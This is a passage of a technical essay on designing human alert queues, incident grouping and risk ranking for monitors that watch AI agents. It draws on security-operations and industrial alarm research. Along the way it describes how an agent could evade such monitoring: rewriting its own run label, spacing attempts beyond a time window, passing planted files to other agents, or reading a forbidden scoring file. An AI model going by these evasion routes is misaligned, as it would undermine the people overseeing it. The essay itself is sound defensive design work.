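Adding less than one alert an hour raises the wait from 40 minutes to more than three hours. When several alerts happen to arrive together, the responder can clear the backlog only in spare time, and at 95% load that is three minutes an hour.

Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company's engineers keep its services running, gives typical response targets of 5 minutes for time-critical services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. With one responder at 80% load, the average wait is longer than 30 minutes. At 75% load the average wait is exactly 30 minutes, but more than a third of alerts wait longer. For 95% of alerts to wait less than 30 minutes, the load has to stay near 35%, or about two alerts an hour, and at that level the responder looks idle to a manager for most of the day.

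These estimated waits are too short for AI agents, whose alerts often share a cause. In the earlier example, 2,000 agents set off 100 alerts in a day. If those alerts arrive at random over 24 hours and someone is always on duty, the load is 69% and the mean wait is about 23 minutes. If a package store fails and all 100 arrive together, the mean wait is more than eight hours and the last alert waits sixteen and a half. Because the daily total is the same in both cases, a designer can't tell from daily or monthly averages whether a team will cope, and should also estimate the largest burst that one common fault could cause.

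True alerts also create a backlog, because they take far longer to handle than false ones. Google estimates that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing the report. If the lone responder at 80% load spends six hours on an incident, about 29 alerts build up. With spare capacity of 1.2 alerts an hour, the responder needs another 24 hours to clear them. An alert about a second attack in that period would wait in the same queue.

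### Alarm-rate targets from the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have had numerical targets for alarm rates for decades. The best known come from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), first issued in 1999. EEMUA regards an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes as very likely acceptable in steady operation, one to two as manageable, and more than ten as very likely unacceptable. After a major upset, up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, while more than 100 would very likely make the operator stop using the alarm system.

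The American standard ISA-18.2 is similar. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both documents to define an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage, for instance more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) notes that ISA-18.2 builds on EEMUA's work, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, the targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them.

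Later experimental work gives some support to the limit for upsets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a study of operators filmed while handling upsets in a realistic simulator, which estimated about 49 seconds of work per alarm. Earlier research on mental workload suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time. Together, these figures give about one minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes.

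Few plants meet the targets. About a third of the 37 operator consoles Reising and Montgomery studied achieved the steady-state rate. Only two came close to the limit for upsets, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The participating companies admitted that their better consoles were over-represented. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's figure of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation.

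The numbers do not apply directly to AI monitoring, because a plant alarm might need 49 seconds of work and an agent transcript ten minutes. If each review took ten minutes, a responder receiving alerts at EEMUA's "very likely acceptable" limit of one per ten minutes would be at 100% load, and the queue would grow without end. Even for plants, companies in the study complained that the targets don't account for context, such as the size of the unit and how much of it runs automatically. IChemE's definition of an alarm also requires a problem that the operator must act on, whereas responders will dismiss most of a monitor's alerts.

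The method behind the upset limit is more useful. A designer can divide the average review time by 0.8 to get the minimum average interval between alerts for one person. For ten-minute reviews, that is 12.5 minutes, or at most 4.8 reviews an hour. This maximum accounts only for workload, and the queueing table shows that meeting a 30-minute target requires a lower rate. Google also bases its limit on the work per case. At six hours per incident, it allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, while EEMUA's figure allows 72 alarms.

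One recommendation needs no conversion. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive advised after the Milford Haven explosion that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

### When the load is too high

Changes described as better detection, the most attractive remedy, often reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Anthropic's classifier, for example, has two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged calls. The second stage cuts false positives to 0.4% but raises misses from 6.6% to 17%. To reduce both errors at once, a monitor generally needs new evidence, such as what the user had permitted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

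Raising the threshold also reduces both alerts and detection, without a second stage, but responders can still find more harmful runs because they can read a larger share of the alerts. Suppose the company in the invented example can staff only five shifts a day, enough for 240 alerts. The share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, which Ndichu and colleagues call the "uninvestigated rate", would be 76%. If the responders pick alerts at random and recognise every true one, they find 0.22 harmful runs a day. Now suppose a higher threshold cuts *f* to 0.01% and *r* to 60%. The responders can read all 100 or so alerts and find 0.6 harmful runs a day, nearly three times as many. However, four in ten harmful runs leave no alert for anyone to find later. The threshold for paging a person can also differ from the one for pausing a run.

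A fixed threshold will usually produce too many alerts or too few. Uetz and colleagues instead rank alerts by risk and have analysts work down the list until their time runs out. This uses all the analysts' available hours, but on a busy day they won't reach some alerts they would have read on a quiet day.

Reading a random sample of alerts suits minor misconduct, where the aim is to find out how common a behaviour is and fix its cause. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of precision, and an attacker cannot predict which alerts will go unread. But reviewers will miss most of the true alerts, so sampling is a poor way to catch a rare disaster.

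Adding staff is the only remedy here that does not change the monitor's coverage. At 80% load, the original example needs 26 shifts a day, or about 36 people working five-day weeks, before holidays and sickness. Each would see a true alert about once in 29 shifts, so the company would pay a great deal for reviewers with very little practice at recognising harm. The case for adding staff is much stronger when the queue is small. If one responder is busy 80% of the time, adding a second to share the queue cuts the mean wait from 40 minutes to about two. However, round-the-clock cover has a high minimum cost. Google puts the smallest single-site team at eight engineers if two are always on call.

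Another option is to wait until signals accumulate before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, because acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Anthropic uses a similar approach. When its classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way, and the system brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Waiting does little harm there because the blocked actions never ran. With a monitor that only watches, the agent keeps acting while the signals accumulate.

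Grouping can reduce the work without discarding any alerts. One review could settle all 100 alerts from the failed package store in ten minutes instead of nearly 17 hours, provided that none of them was about something else.

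## Grouping related events into incidents

A monitoring system groups alerts into one incident when they share a property, such as an agent, a run, a credential or a server. This property is called the **grouping key**, and whether one review can safely settle many alerts depends on it. A key that is too broad puts unrelated alerts in one incident (over-merging), and a key that is too narrow splits related alerts across separate incidents (under-merging).

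Suppose monitors raise 640 alerts in an hour. Of these, 600 come from an evaluation in which a company gives 200 copies of an agent the same test task. Every copy has tried to change files on the same package server, and each has set off three alerts. The other 40 alerts come from 40 separate coding sessions, one each. Of those sessions, 39 have nothing to do with the server, but one included an attempt to change files on it.

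| Grouping key | Incidents from the evaluation | Further incidents from coding sessions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent or session | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Run or session | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| Shared server, other sessions separate | 1, including one coding session | 39 | 40 |

Grouping by run removes nearly all the repetition. Grouping by server instead removes only one more incident, so a team that judged its grouping by incident count would see almost no difference. But only grouping by server shows that the coding session is part of the same incident, and that changes what the responder should suspect. If only the evaluation were affected, the likely cause would be its instructions or its sandbox, and pausing it would probably be enough. The coding session had different instructions and its own user, so the server may be at fault, or one agent may have left something there that others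 picked up. In either case, pausing the evaluation would leave the coding session running.

### One format and a list of entities

A firewall may record the package server by its network address, while the agent's transcript gives its name and the identity log shows only which account signed in. Before software can link these records, it has to translate them into one format with fields for the time, detector, kind of event, agent, session, run, action, target and whether the action succeeded. It also needs a lookup table to match addresses to server names. The logs' clocks have to agree, because if one runs a minute slow, a 30-second window will miss most of the links to that log. Each translated record should keep a pointer to the original, which the responder may need as evidence.

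The next step is to extract the entities, meaning the accounts, files, servers and other things that an alert concerns. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone must decide how to do this for every type of alert. For AI agents, the extraction should also record what part each entity played. Coding agents routinely and legitimately fetch software from a package server. If the extraction lists every server that a session contacted, all 40 coding sessions may share the package server with the evaluation, and the 640 alerts would then be grouped into one incident. The server should count as an entity only where it is the target of the flagged behaviour.

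If alerts are grouped by run label, an agent that can write its own label can move its alerts into another agent's incident or scatter them across many incidents. The system that launches the run should therefore assign the label, and the agent should not be able to change it.

### Four ways to link alerts

The simplest way to link events is by an exact shared source, such as the same session, rule or case number. Prometheus' *Alertmanager*, the documentation for a widely used open-source alerting tool, gives an example similar to the problem of identical agents. A network fault cuts off half the copies of a service from their database, and each of those copies raises an alert. The tool groups the alerts by cluster and alert name and sends one page listing the affected copies.

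This method needs only a reliable identifier, and responders can easily see why two alerts are together. It groups alerts wrongly when the identifier doesn't correspond to a cause. Microsoft's *Azure Monitor Alerts* describes an AI agent that investigates faults in cloud services and groups alerts by the rule that raised them. If one rule had raised all 640 alerts in the example, the agent would put them in one investigation, including those from the 39 unrelated sessions. It would also open two investigations for a single act that triggered two rules.

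Software can also link alerts with similar patterns of behaviour, even if they have no account or server in common. The system in *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (2026) lists the distinct alert types in each 30-second window, and for each source machine over 120 seconds, then searches these lists for recurring sequences. It sets a minimum frequency of 1% to 5%, depending on how much data has come in. This works for repeated patterns, but an unusual attack that happens once will fall below the threshold.

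Eckhoff and colleagues instead compare new groups of alerts with groups from past incidents. They train a neural network called a graph matching network to measure how similar two groups are, and leave out IP addresses and user names so that it learns behavior rather than identity. When two groups match, the analyst can see how the earlier incident ended. The method needs a well-kept library of past incidents, which few AI developers probably have yet. It separated two kinds of attack well when the groups held 15 to 100 alerts, although the test for each kind contained only two true groups. Scans of a website produced groups of 1,400 to 13,300 alerts, which were slow to compare because the computation grows with the product of the two groups' sizes.

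Grouping by similarity has another weakness with AI agents. Copies of one model tend to behave alike anyway, so similar conduct is poor evidence that two runs have influenced each other. This makes similarity a bad way to decide which runs to contain together, though it works well for finding a badly worded prompt that affects many runs.

A graph of shared entities can group related alerts that have no single key in common. Each alert is a point, and a line joins any two alerts that share an entity. Suppose alert A concerns a server, alert B concerns a credential, and alert C shows someone using that credential on that server. A and B share nothing, but both connect to C, so all three form one incident. The method needs accurate entities, and it can group unrelated alerts when they share a very common one. The Western Australian government's SOC, WA SOC, warns about the internet address that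 a whole office shares. If that address is the only entity in the alerts, they may all end up in one incident.

The remaining method looks for a known sequence of attack steps. Ndichu and colleagues give a typical one for an office network: a deceptive email, stolen credentials, movement to other machines, higher privileges, data collection and finally data removal. Each step may look ordinary and be reported by a different detector, so the order of the steps reveals the attack. People write these sequences by hand, or a model learns them from past alerts. An attacker can evade a learned sequence by changing the timing of the steps, and neither kind of sequence covers a new route. Few sequences have been catalogued for AI agents so far, but a refusal followed by a disguised second attempt is an obvious one to start with.

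A system can apply several grouping methods in order of reliability. Google's *Configure alert grouping*, which documents the company's security operations product, describes a setting that first looks for a case with the same identifier from the original system and, if there is none, looks for one with a shared entity. An equivalent for AI agents would be to group alerts by run first and then use the entity graph to join related runs and sessions. The system should check the entity graph even after it finds a matching run, because otherwise the coding session in the example would stay separate.

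### How two systems build the graph

Eckhoff and colleagues copy the habit of an analyst who sees a suspicious address, searches for other alerts that mention it, finds a user name in one of them and searches for that too. Their algorithm does these searches in advance, as each alert arrives:

1. It keeps a list of every address and user name that has appeared, with the most recent alert for each.
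2. When a new alert arrives, it looks up the alert's addresses and user names. For every match it draws a line from the earlier alert to the new one and records what they share and how far apart they were.
3. The new alert takes the earlier one's place in the list.
4. It removes any line longer than a time limit, which can differ for addresses and user names. The alerts that remain connected form a group.

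Each alert connects only to the most recent earlier alert with the same property, which keeps the graph small. The 601 alerts about the package server would form a chain with 600 lines, whereas joining every pair would take 180,300. If a harmless address, such as a proxy's, links unrelated systems, the operators can add it to a list of values that never create lines.

*GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes the system that groups alerts in Microsoft Defender, a security product with hundreds of thousands of customer organisations. Every few minutes, the system compares the last 35 minutes of alerts with the last 72 hours of alerts from the same organisation and pairs those that match on any of 17 types of entity. It then discards most of the pairs, including those whose alerts are too far apart in time for the type of entity they share. File names and file hashes (fingerprints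 of a file's contents) count as matches only if Microsoft's threat intelligence connects them with known malicious files, because harmless files are so common.

The next checks guard against what Freitas and Gharib call "black hole" incidents, which absorb an organisation's alerts whether or not they are related. Nearly half of all alerts come from detectors that customers wrote, and some of these detectors produce thousands of useless alerts a day. A detector's alerts can join another detector's only if it averages fewer than 20 alerts a day and less than 6% of the organisation's total. Its alerts must also name a limited number of different entities, usually no more than four of each type. Alerts from a detector that exceeds these limits can still join others from the same detector.

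If two alerts share several entities, GraphWeaver keeps only the link with the highest priority. A cloud session ranks first and a range of IP addresses last. Each connected set of alerts becomes an incident. Finally, GraphWeaver computes a minimum spanning tree, the smallest set of links that keeps each incident's alerts connected. If alerts A, B and C are all linked to one another, any two of the three links are enough.

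In the example, the noise check could remove the link that the responder most needs. If the detector that watches evaluations regularly produced bursts of 600 alerts, it would exceed the limit of 20 a day, and GraphWeaver would not link its alerts to the one that a different detector had raised about the coding session. Microsoft's threat researchers chose these limits for office networks, where a detector that raises hundreds of alerts a day is usually just noisy. With identical agents, hundreds of alerts may well come from one real event. A designer could count a burst from one run as a single alert before applying such a limit.

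Eckhoff and colleagues' system groups alerts from a single step of an attack, while GraphWeaver tries to assemble the whole attack. Both have some support. Eckhoff and colleagues' system produced cleaner groups than a method based on time alone, and Microsoft uses GraphWeaver in a live product. According to Ndichu and colleagues, however, researchers have tested most such methods on public benchmarks or simulations, so there is little independent evidence of how well they work in a SOC.

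### Keys for AI agents

None of GraphWeaver's 17 entity types was made for AI agents. Cloud sessions, applications and cloud resources come closest. The table applies the same reasoning to the keys an AI developer has. Its time limits are untested suggestions.

| Key | What it can reveal | How it goes wrong | Suggested time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent or session | Repeated attempts by one agent | Gives every copy its own incident when they share a fault | Life of the session |
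| Run | A fault common to copies with the same instructions | Misses the same trouble outside the run | Life of the run |
| Evaluation task | A task that provokes the same conduct in run after run | Joins unrelated conduct on a popular task | Until someone changes the task |
| Model checkpoint | A tendency that arrived with one version of the model | Joins almost everything while that version is in wide use | Use as a label, not a link |
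| Shared credential | Agents with the same access, perhaps because one took it from another | Joins every user of a common service account | Until revocation, and for later attempts to use it |
| Shared storage | Files or messages that pass between agents | Joins every reader of a common server | As long as the file exists |

A model checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. If nearly all of a company's agents run on the same checkpoint, grouping alerts by checkpoint is as useless as grouping them by an office's shared internet address. The checkpoint is still worth recording with each alert, because it lets the company compare alert rates between checkpoints. If agents on a new checkpoint set off alerts in 3% of runs and agents on the old one did so in 1%, the change in the model may be the cause, provided the tasks are similar. Grouping all of the new checkpoint's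 alerts into one incident would not help with this comparison.

Grouping alerts by evaluation task can connect related events from different runs, which grouping by run identifier can't do. Suppose a task contains a scoring file that agents can reach but should not read, and agents try to read it on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, in three runs with different checkpoints. Grouping by run produces three incidents that each look like an isolated lapse, while grouping by task produces a single incident that points to the file someone should move.

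A shared credential is stronger evidence that events are related, because it gives agents access to the same systems. If two sessions that should have separate credentials use the same one, that warrants its own alert. A service account that hundreds of agents share by design is weak evidence. It is better to give each run its own credential, which also lets a responder revoke one without stopping the other runs.

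Storage is the grouping key most likely to expose agents that coordinate, since they need somewhere to exchange information. If agent A writes a file and agent B later reads it, A may have influenced B, whereas two agents that only read the same public library have not influenced each other through it. The software should therefore link alerts through a particular file or folder that one agent wrote and another opened, and use the whole server only when the logs don't show which file it was. In the example, the link through the server gives the responder a reason to look for such a file but does not prove that one exists.

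### Choosing the time window

Even a good grouping key needs a time limit, because two agents' misuse of the same server a year apart is probably unrelated. Microsoft's agent for cloud faults uses a three-hour window by default, and customers can set it from one to 24 hours. If the same alert rule fires five times within the window, the agent investigates once and shows a count of five. Google's default is two hours, with a maximum of 24. Neither company's documentation explains its choice of default, so these values are starting points.

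Published systems use very different time limits for grouping events. Eckhoff and colleagues used limits between zero and 100 seconds. GraphWeaver allows eight hours for an IP address, 24 for a user or device, 48 for a cloud session and 72 for an email campaign. The systems' purposes explain much of the difference, since one step of an automated attack may take seconds and a whole attack several days. Some of the rest is presumably due to how reliably each identifier keeps referring to the same thing. An IP address can pass to another machine, while a session identifier still refers to the same session. In AI monitoring, a sandbox's IP address may belong to a different agent within minutes, so it needs a much shorter limit than eight hours.

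The 601 alerts about the server in the example arrive on average six seconds apart. If they arrive at random and only the server links them, a limit of three seconds on the gap between alerts splits them into about 365 groups. A 30-second limit produces about five groups, and a 100-second limit almost certainly produces a single group. Eckhoff and colleagues used all three limits for IP addresses, choosing the limit separately for each kind of attack. In live monitoring, nobody knows the kind of attack in advance, so a designer has to choose limits that work tolerably for all kinds.

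The grouping also depends on when the time window starts. If a three-hour window runs from the first alert, a fault that recurs every two hours produces a new incident every second time. If the window restarts with each alert, the same fault produces one incident that stays open as long as the fault keeps recurring. *PROVEX* (2025) describes KAIROS, a system that instead divides time into 15-minute blocks and joins successive suspicious blocks if the same entities appear in both. In the paper's example, an attack that began at 11:00 and ended at about 12:15 becomes one incident of five blocks, though a block without suspicious activity in the middle could split it in two.

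An attacker can also evade any fixed window by waiting longer than the window between attempts. Under a three-hour window, an agent that makes one attempt every four hours would produce a separate incident each time. Grouping keys that have their own lifetime avoid this problem. Google applies no time limit when it groups by the original system's identifier, and a run identifier can work the same way. If one agent plants a file on Monday and another opens it on Friday, the file connects the two regardless of the gap.

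For the remaining keys, past cases are the best guide. For each type of entity, Freitas and Gharib collect the time gaps of the links that GraphWeaver accepted and of those it rejected. Threat researchers use these to check whether a longer window would recover real links or a shorter one would remove false ones. An AI developer can do the same with a few dozen incidents that responders have sorted by hand.

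### Severity and notification

An incident needs its own severity, which the software should update whenever an alert joins. Counting alerts is a poor way to set it. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, note that a broad incident may be ransomware spreading through a company or a noisy detector repeating itself. Their ranking method for Microsoft Defender breaks each incident into components, such as a detector, an attack technique or a critical machine, and adds up a score for each:

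component score = rarity × 3*n* / (*n* + 2)

Here *n* is how often the component occurs in the incident, and 3 and 2 come from settings Microsoft chose. This version leaves out a correction for the incident's length. Ten occurrences count 2.5 times as much as one, and 600 count just under three times as much. Rarity is the logarithm of how uncommon the component was in the past month's incidents, so a component found in one incident in 10,000 has four times the weight of a component found in one in ten. One occurrence of the rarer component therefore counts more than 600 occurrences of the other.

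The correction for length weakens this in large incidents. In an incident ten times the average length, a component that occurs once counts for only a quarter of its usual value, though a cap on components may reduce this effect. Components new to the system score nothing until the next training round. Both rules make sense for ranking familiar attacks, but they work poorly for monitoring AI agents, where the alert that matters may be a single alert about a new kind of behavior among hundreds of repeats.

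A safer rule for agents is to never rank an incident below its most serious alert. *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* describes a system that roughly follows this rule. It takes the highest severity in the time window and raises it when several detectors agree. Agreement should raise the severity only if the detectors use different evidence, because two AI monitors that read the same misleading transcript can easily make the same mistake.

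Once an incident exists, a further alert does not by itself justify another page. Grafana, a company that makes monitoring software, uses three timers for each group of alerts. They set the wait before the first notification, before a notification that the group has changed, and before a reminder if it hasn't. Prometheus has given defaults of 30 seconds, five minutes and four hours. If the 601 alerts arrive steadily, those settings would send about 12 notifications in the hour instead of 601, because every new alert counts as a change. That is a large improvement, but a responder already working on the incident doesn't need to be told every five minutes that it has grown.

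The system should instead notify people when the incident's state changes, such as when the incident opens or reopens, its severity rises, containment runs or fails, or the trouble reaches a new kind of entity. Another 50 alerts from agents in the same evaluation only increase a counter. The coding session's alert does change the state, because the trouble has spread beyond the evaluation. Microsoft's agent for cloud faults would treat both cases the same way, because it adds repeat alerts silently and updates only the count and the time of the latest alert.

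Alertmanager has two other controls that need more caution. Inhibition mutes alerts while a related alert is active. For example, it can mute all alerts about a cluster already known to be unreachable. An optional limit drops new alerts once too many with the same name are active. Dropping an alert destroys evidence, while muting its notification keeps the alert available for later, so a security team should limit pages but keep the alert records.

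### Closing, reopening, merging and splitting

A responder should close an incident only after recording whether it was real, what caused it and what changed in response. A lack of new alerts is weak grounds for closing, because the agent may have finished what it was trying to do or may be waiting. For AI agents, it is more useful to require that every affected run has ended or resumed with a fix, and that nobody can still use an exposed credential.

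The published advice on reopening conflicts:

| Product or adviser | What happens when a matching alert follows a closed incident |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft's agent for cloud faults | It reopens the investigation within the merging window |
| Google's security operations product | It opens a new case by default, but Google recommends reopening when the source identifier matches |
| Microsoft Defender | It leaves the incident closed |
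| WA SOC | It advises teams always to disable reopening |

The disagreement is partly due to the type of key. Google recommends reopening only for an exact identifier from the original system, where the new alert very probably continues the old case. A match on an address or a user name is much weaker evidence of this. Reopening keeps the history together, but the responder may carry over the old verdict and pay little attention to an alert that joins a case marked "false alarm". For AI agents, it seems reasonable to reopen an incident when the same run or credential returns, and otherwise to open a new incident linked to the old one.

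A link between two incidents can also appear after both have owners. Microsoft explains that Defender merges incidents by moving the alerts from one into the other, closing the emptied incident and redirecting references to the one that remains. It does not merge incidents that belong to two different people, or that analysts have classified differently, for instance one as true and the other as false. These rules protect work in progress. In the example, however, if the evaluation team owned one incident and a security analyst owned the coding session's, Defender would keep them apart until someone removed one of the owners and merged them by hand. At the least, the software should notify both owners of the link.

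Size limits can split an incident that belongs together. According to Google's documentation, a case can hold at most 30 alerts before a new one starts. The 601 alerts about the package server would fill 20 cases, with one alert left for a twenty-first. If the coding session's alert came last, it would be alone in that case. Microsoft limits incidents in Sentinel, another of its security products, to 150 alerts, so the same alerts would need at least five incidents. A designer can avoid this by storing each agent's repeats as one entry with a count, or by linking the overflow cases under a parent incident.

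Analysts can correct over-merging by splitting incidents by hand. In Defender, an analyst can move alerts to another incident or to a new one, but every alert must belong to an incident. The software can make this easier by showing why it linked each pair of alerts, as the lines in Eckhoff and colleagues' graph do. If the analyst marks "same proxy address" as a bad reason, the software can remove every link based on it and add the address to the list of values to ignore. This is harder with a minimum spanning tree, which discards redundant links, because removing a remaining link may cut off an alert that a discarded link would have kept connected. The software should therefore store the discarded links and recompute the incident after each correction.

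## What grouping and ranking save, and what they can hide

Grouping and ranking could give responders fewer items to review, less work or better decisions. Most published results measure only the number of items, which can fall without saving responders any time.

Suppose a team receives 480 alerts a day and spends two minutes on each, for a total of 16 hours. Software then groups them into 48 incidents of ten alerts each. The team has 90% fewer items, but it saves time only if an incident takes less than 20 minutes to read, which is how long its ten alerts would take one by one. At 10 minutes per incident the total drops to 8 hours, and at 30 minutes it rises to 24. Grouping is likely to save time when the alerts are repeats, because the later ones add almost nothing, and less likely to when each alert records a different step of an attack. An incident of the second kind may still deserve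 the extra time, since the responder sees the whole attack, but a count of items measures neither that benefit nor the time spent.

The results for GraphWeaver, which groups alerts in Microsoft Defender, have this problem. Freitas and Gharib report that it reduced the rate of incidents containing only one alert by 7%, and that this saves security teams millions of hours of investigation a year, but they don't describe measuring anyone's time. GraphWeaver also stores 7.4 times fewer links between alerts than Microsoft's older method, which reduces storage and computing but not the amount analysts have to read.

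Freitas and Gharib estimate that 99% of links are correct, based on customer feedback and a review of thousands of links by Microsoft's researchers. But an incident with 100 alerts needs 99 links to connect them, and if errors are independent, the chance that all 99 are correct is only 37%. The estimate also covers only the links that GraphWeaver made, so it doesn't measure how many related alerts GraphWeaver failed to connect.

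Eckhoff and colleagues measured the quality of groups more directly, on simulated attacks. With their graph method, 82% of the alerts in a group belonged to the same attack step, compared with 30% when they grouped by time alone. Nearly all of that gap came from one attack, data theft through DNS queries. Without it, the figures were 99.9% and 95.7%. This measure, called purity, detects over-merging but not under-merging, because a group with a single alert is always pure. Eckhoff and colleagues did not test whether analysts worked faster or made better decisions with the groups.

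### Ranking alerts by risk

A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic are each too common to investigate. All three on one computer within a day may mean that malicious software is sending data out. Risk-based alerting, which practitioners have used since about 2018, is designed to catch such combinations. It gives every alert a risk score, adds up the scores for each machine or user, and notifies a person only when the total is high.

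Companies that adopted this scoring report large improvements. Uetz and colleagues cite one that cut its alerts by 80%, another that cut them 800-fold, and a third where the true-positive rate rose from 7% to 33%. These figures come from talks at conferences held by Splunk, whose software popularised the method, and Uetz and colleagues treat them as anecdotal. A company that overhauls its alerting will often fix its worst detection rules at the same time, so we can't tell how much the scoring contributed. We also can't tell from a fall in alerts how many attacks the company now misses, because switching off the noisiest detectors could cut alerts by 80% too.

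Uetz and colleagues, mostly at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, ran what they describe as the first systematic evaluation. They identified five hypotheses about what distinguishes true alerts from false ones and used each to rank the alerts in eight datasets. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

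| Hypothesis: an alert is riskier if | Best time window | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| many different rules fire on the same machine (variety) | 1 hour | 0.87 |
| many alerts of any kind concern the same machine (accumulation) | 1 minute | 0.81 |
| its rule has a high severity level | none | 0.72 |
| it does not recur at regular intervals (aperiodicity) | 1 day | 0.57 |
| alerts of its type are rare (rarity) | 1 day | 0.48 |
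| Weighted combination of all five | as above | 0.92 |

They set the combination's weights on seven datasets and tested them on the eighth, then repeated this for each dataset. Six of the eight datasets form pairs in which two tools recorded the same simulated attack, so when one of a pair was tested, the other had helped to set the weights. This made the test a little easier, but it probably made little difference because there were only five coarse weights to set.

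The gain is clearest when analysts can read only the top tenth of the alerts. In one dataset with 44 true alerts among 9,186, the combined ranking put 43 of them in the top tenth, while ranking by severity put about 29 there. In another, with 51 true alerts among 1,819, the figures were 50 and about eight. Analysts would still read mostly false alerts. In the first dataset, only about one in 21 of the roughly 919 alerts in the top tenth would be true. Ranking by severity would also have done better if judged by attacks found rather than alerts found, because the true alerts in each dataset came from one simulated attack with several steps, and an analyst might have noticed it from 29 alerts or even eight.

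Ranking alerts by rarity failed in one dataset because an attack produced thousands of identical alerts within minutes. The harmless alerts were therefore rarer and ranked above the attack. A fault shared by 2,000 copies of an AI agent would have the same effect.

The best results also require waiting, because the combined ranking scores an alert partly by what happens after it. The variety measure is final only after 30 minutes, and the measures that use a day take longer. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, hardly better than ranking by severity. However, four of the datasets are less than two hours long and offer little history. On the other four, which last from nearly four days to four weeks, ranking from earlier alerts averaged 0.89, compared with 0.71 for severity. Ranking in real time therefore seems workable once a system has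 a few days of history, but a run that has just begun won't have any.

This evaluation measured how well software orders alerts. It did not measure analysts' time, and Uetz and colleagues call for studies with analysts to find out whether the method reduces fatigue. Only one of the eight datasets contains ordinary activity from a real company, though the ranking did very well on that one.

### Ranking whole incidents

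Freitas and colleagues had experts test Microsoft Defender's incident ranking on the queues of 1,000 customers. The experts read each full queue and chose the incidents that deserved attention first, without seeing the software's choices. On average, 92.8% of the software's top ten matched the experts' choices. The match was 52.1% for ranking by severity, 46.7% for ranking by number of alerts and 13.7% for ranking by time. The weak result for counting alerts supports the earlier argument against using that count to set an incident's severity.

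The score drops to 79.3% without the adjustments that Microsoft's security researchers make by hand to the weights of particular components. Security researchers also made the reference rankings, so some of the improvement may reflect shared opinions about which detectors matter. Microsoft has not published the adjustments, so another company would have to make its own, and an AI developer would have little past experience to base them on.

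After launch, analysts opened the alert details of 5.8% more incidents in the software's top ten than in the top ten by severity. Freitas and colleagues say this is not a causal estimate of productivity, because analysts were already looking at the queue in the new order, and position affects what people open. More opened incidents could also mean more work. The study is therefore evidence that the ranking agrees with experts, but it does not show whether analysts save time or make fewer mistakes.

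The ranking orders incidents by urgency but, unlike triage, does not decide whether they are real, so every incident stays in the queue. If the team never reaches a low-ranked incident, the effect is still the same as deleting it.

### Letting an AI model close alerts

A language model that reads alerts first and closes the harmless ones could save much more work, but at a higher risk. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on 114 alerts from a day and a half, 65 of them true. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, leaving about three a day instead of 33, which a team that tracked only false alerts would count as a success. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack. The detectors had caught 39 of 73 attacks, and for between 12 and 17 of those 39, the model left no alert in the analysts' queue.

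This result does not hold for every system. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent that investigates security incidents missed 14 of 475 true cases but forwarded 85 of 319 false ones. That false-positive rate is too high for a queue in which true alerts are very rare. If one alert in 10,000 belonged to an attack, as in the large SOC mentioned earlier, the same error rates would leave about 2,700 false alerts for every true one.

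Access to evidence seems to explain some of the difference between systems. Eilertsen and colleagues gave four models a vague alert about a simulated attack and a summary of the network logs, and ran each model 100 times. No model called the attack malicious in any run. When the models could search the logs with queries they chose, they called it malicious in 81% to 100% of runs and harmless in at most 4%. But the only model that called the attack malicious every time also answered "uncertain" in every run on harmless activity, so it would have saved the analysts no decisions. All the attack runs used the same attack and the same alert, so the experiment is a better test of consistency than of general skill.

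*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five AI approaches on 1,247 alerts and found 26 attacks that all five missed, so asking a second model for its opinion would not have caught them. The paper's own system, AIDA, passed 23 of the 26 to analysts. AIDA made an average of 4.8 queries before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. The extra checking before a dismissal is sensible, because a wrong dismissal can hide an attack, while a needless escalation wastes minutes. AIDA also never reached a decision on a real attack without retrieving some records.

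In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) investigated alerts more extensively by splitting the work among several cooperating models, which took a median of 152 seconds per alert instead of 45 for a single model with the same tools. They report that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. But they describe calculating this rate from alerts that the system had called non-actionable, so it may count dismissed attacks rather than false alarms. Like the other tests of AI triage so far, theirs measured the software's verdicts, not analysts' work.

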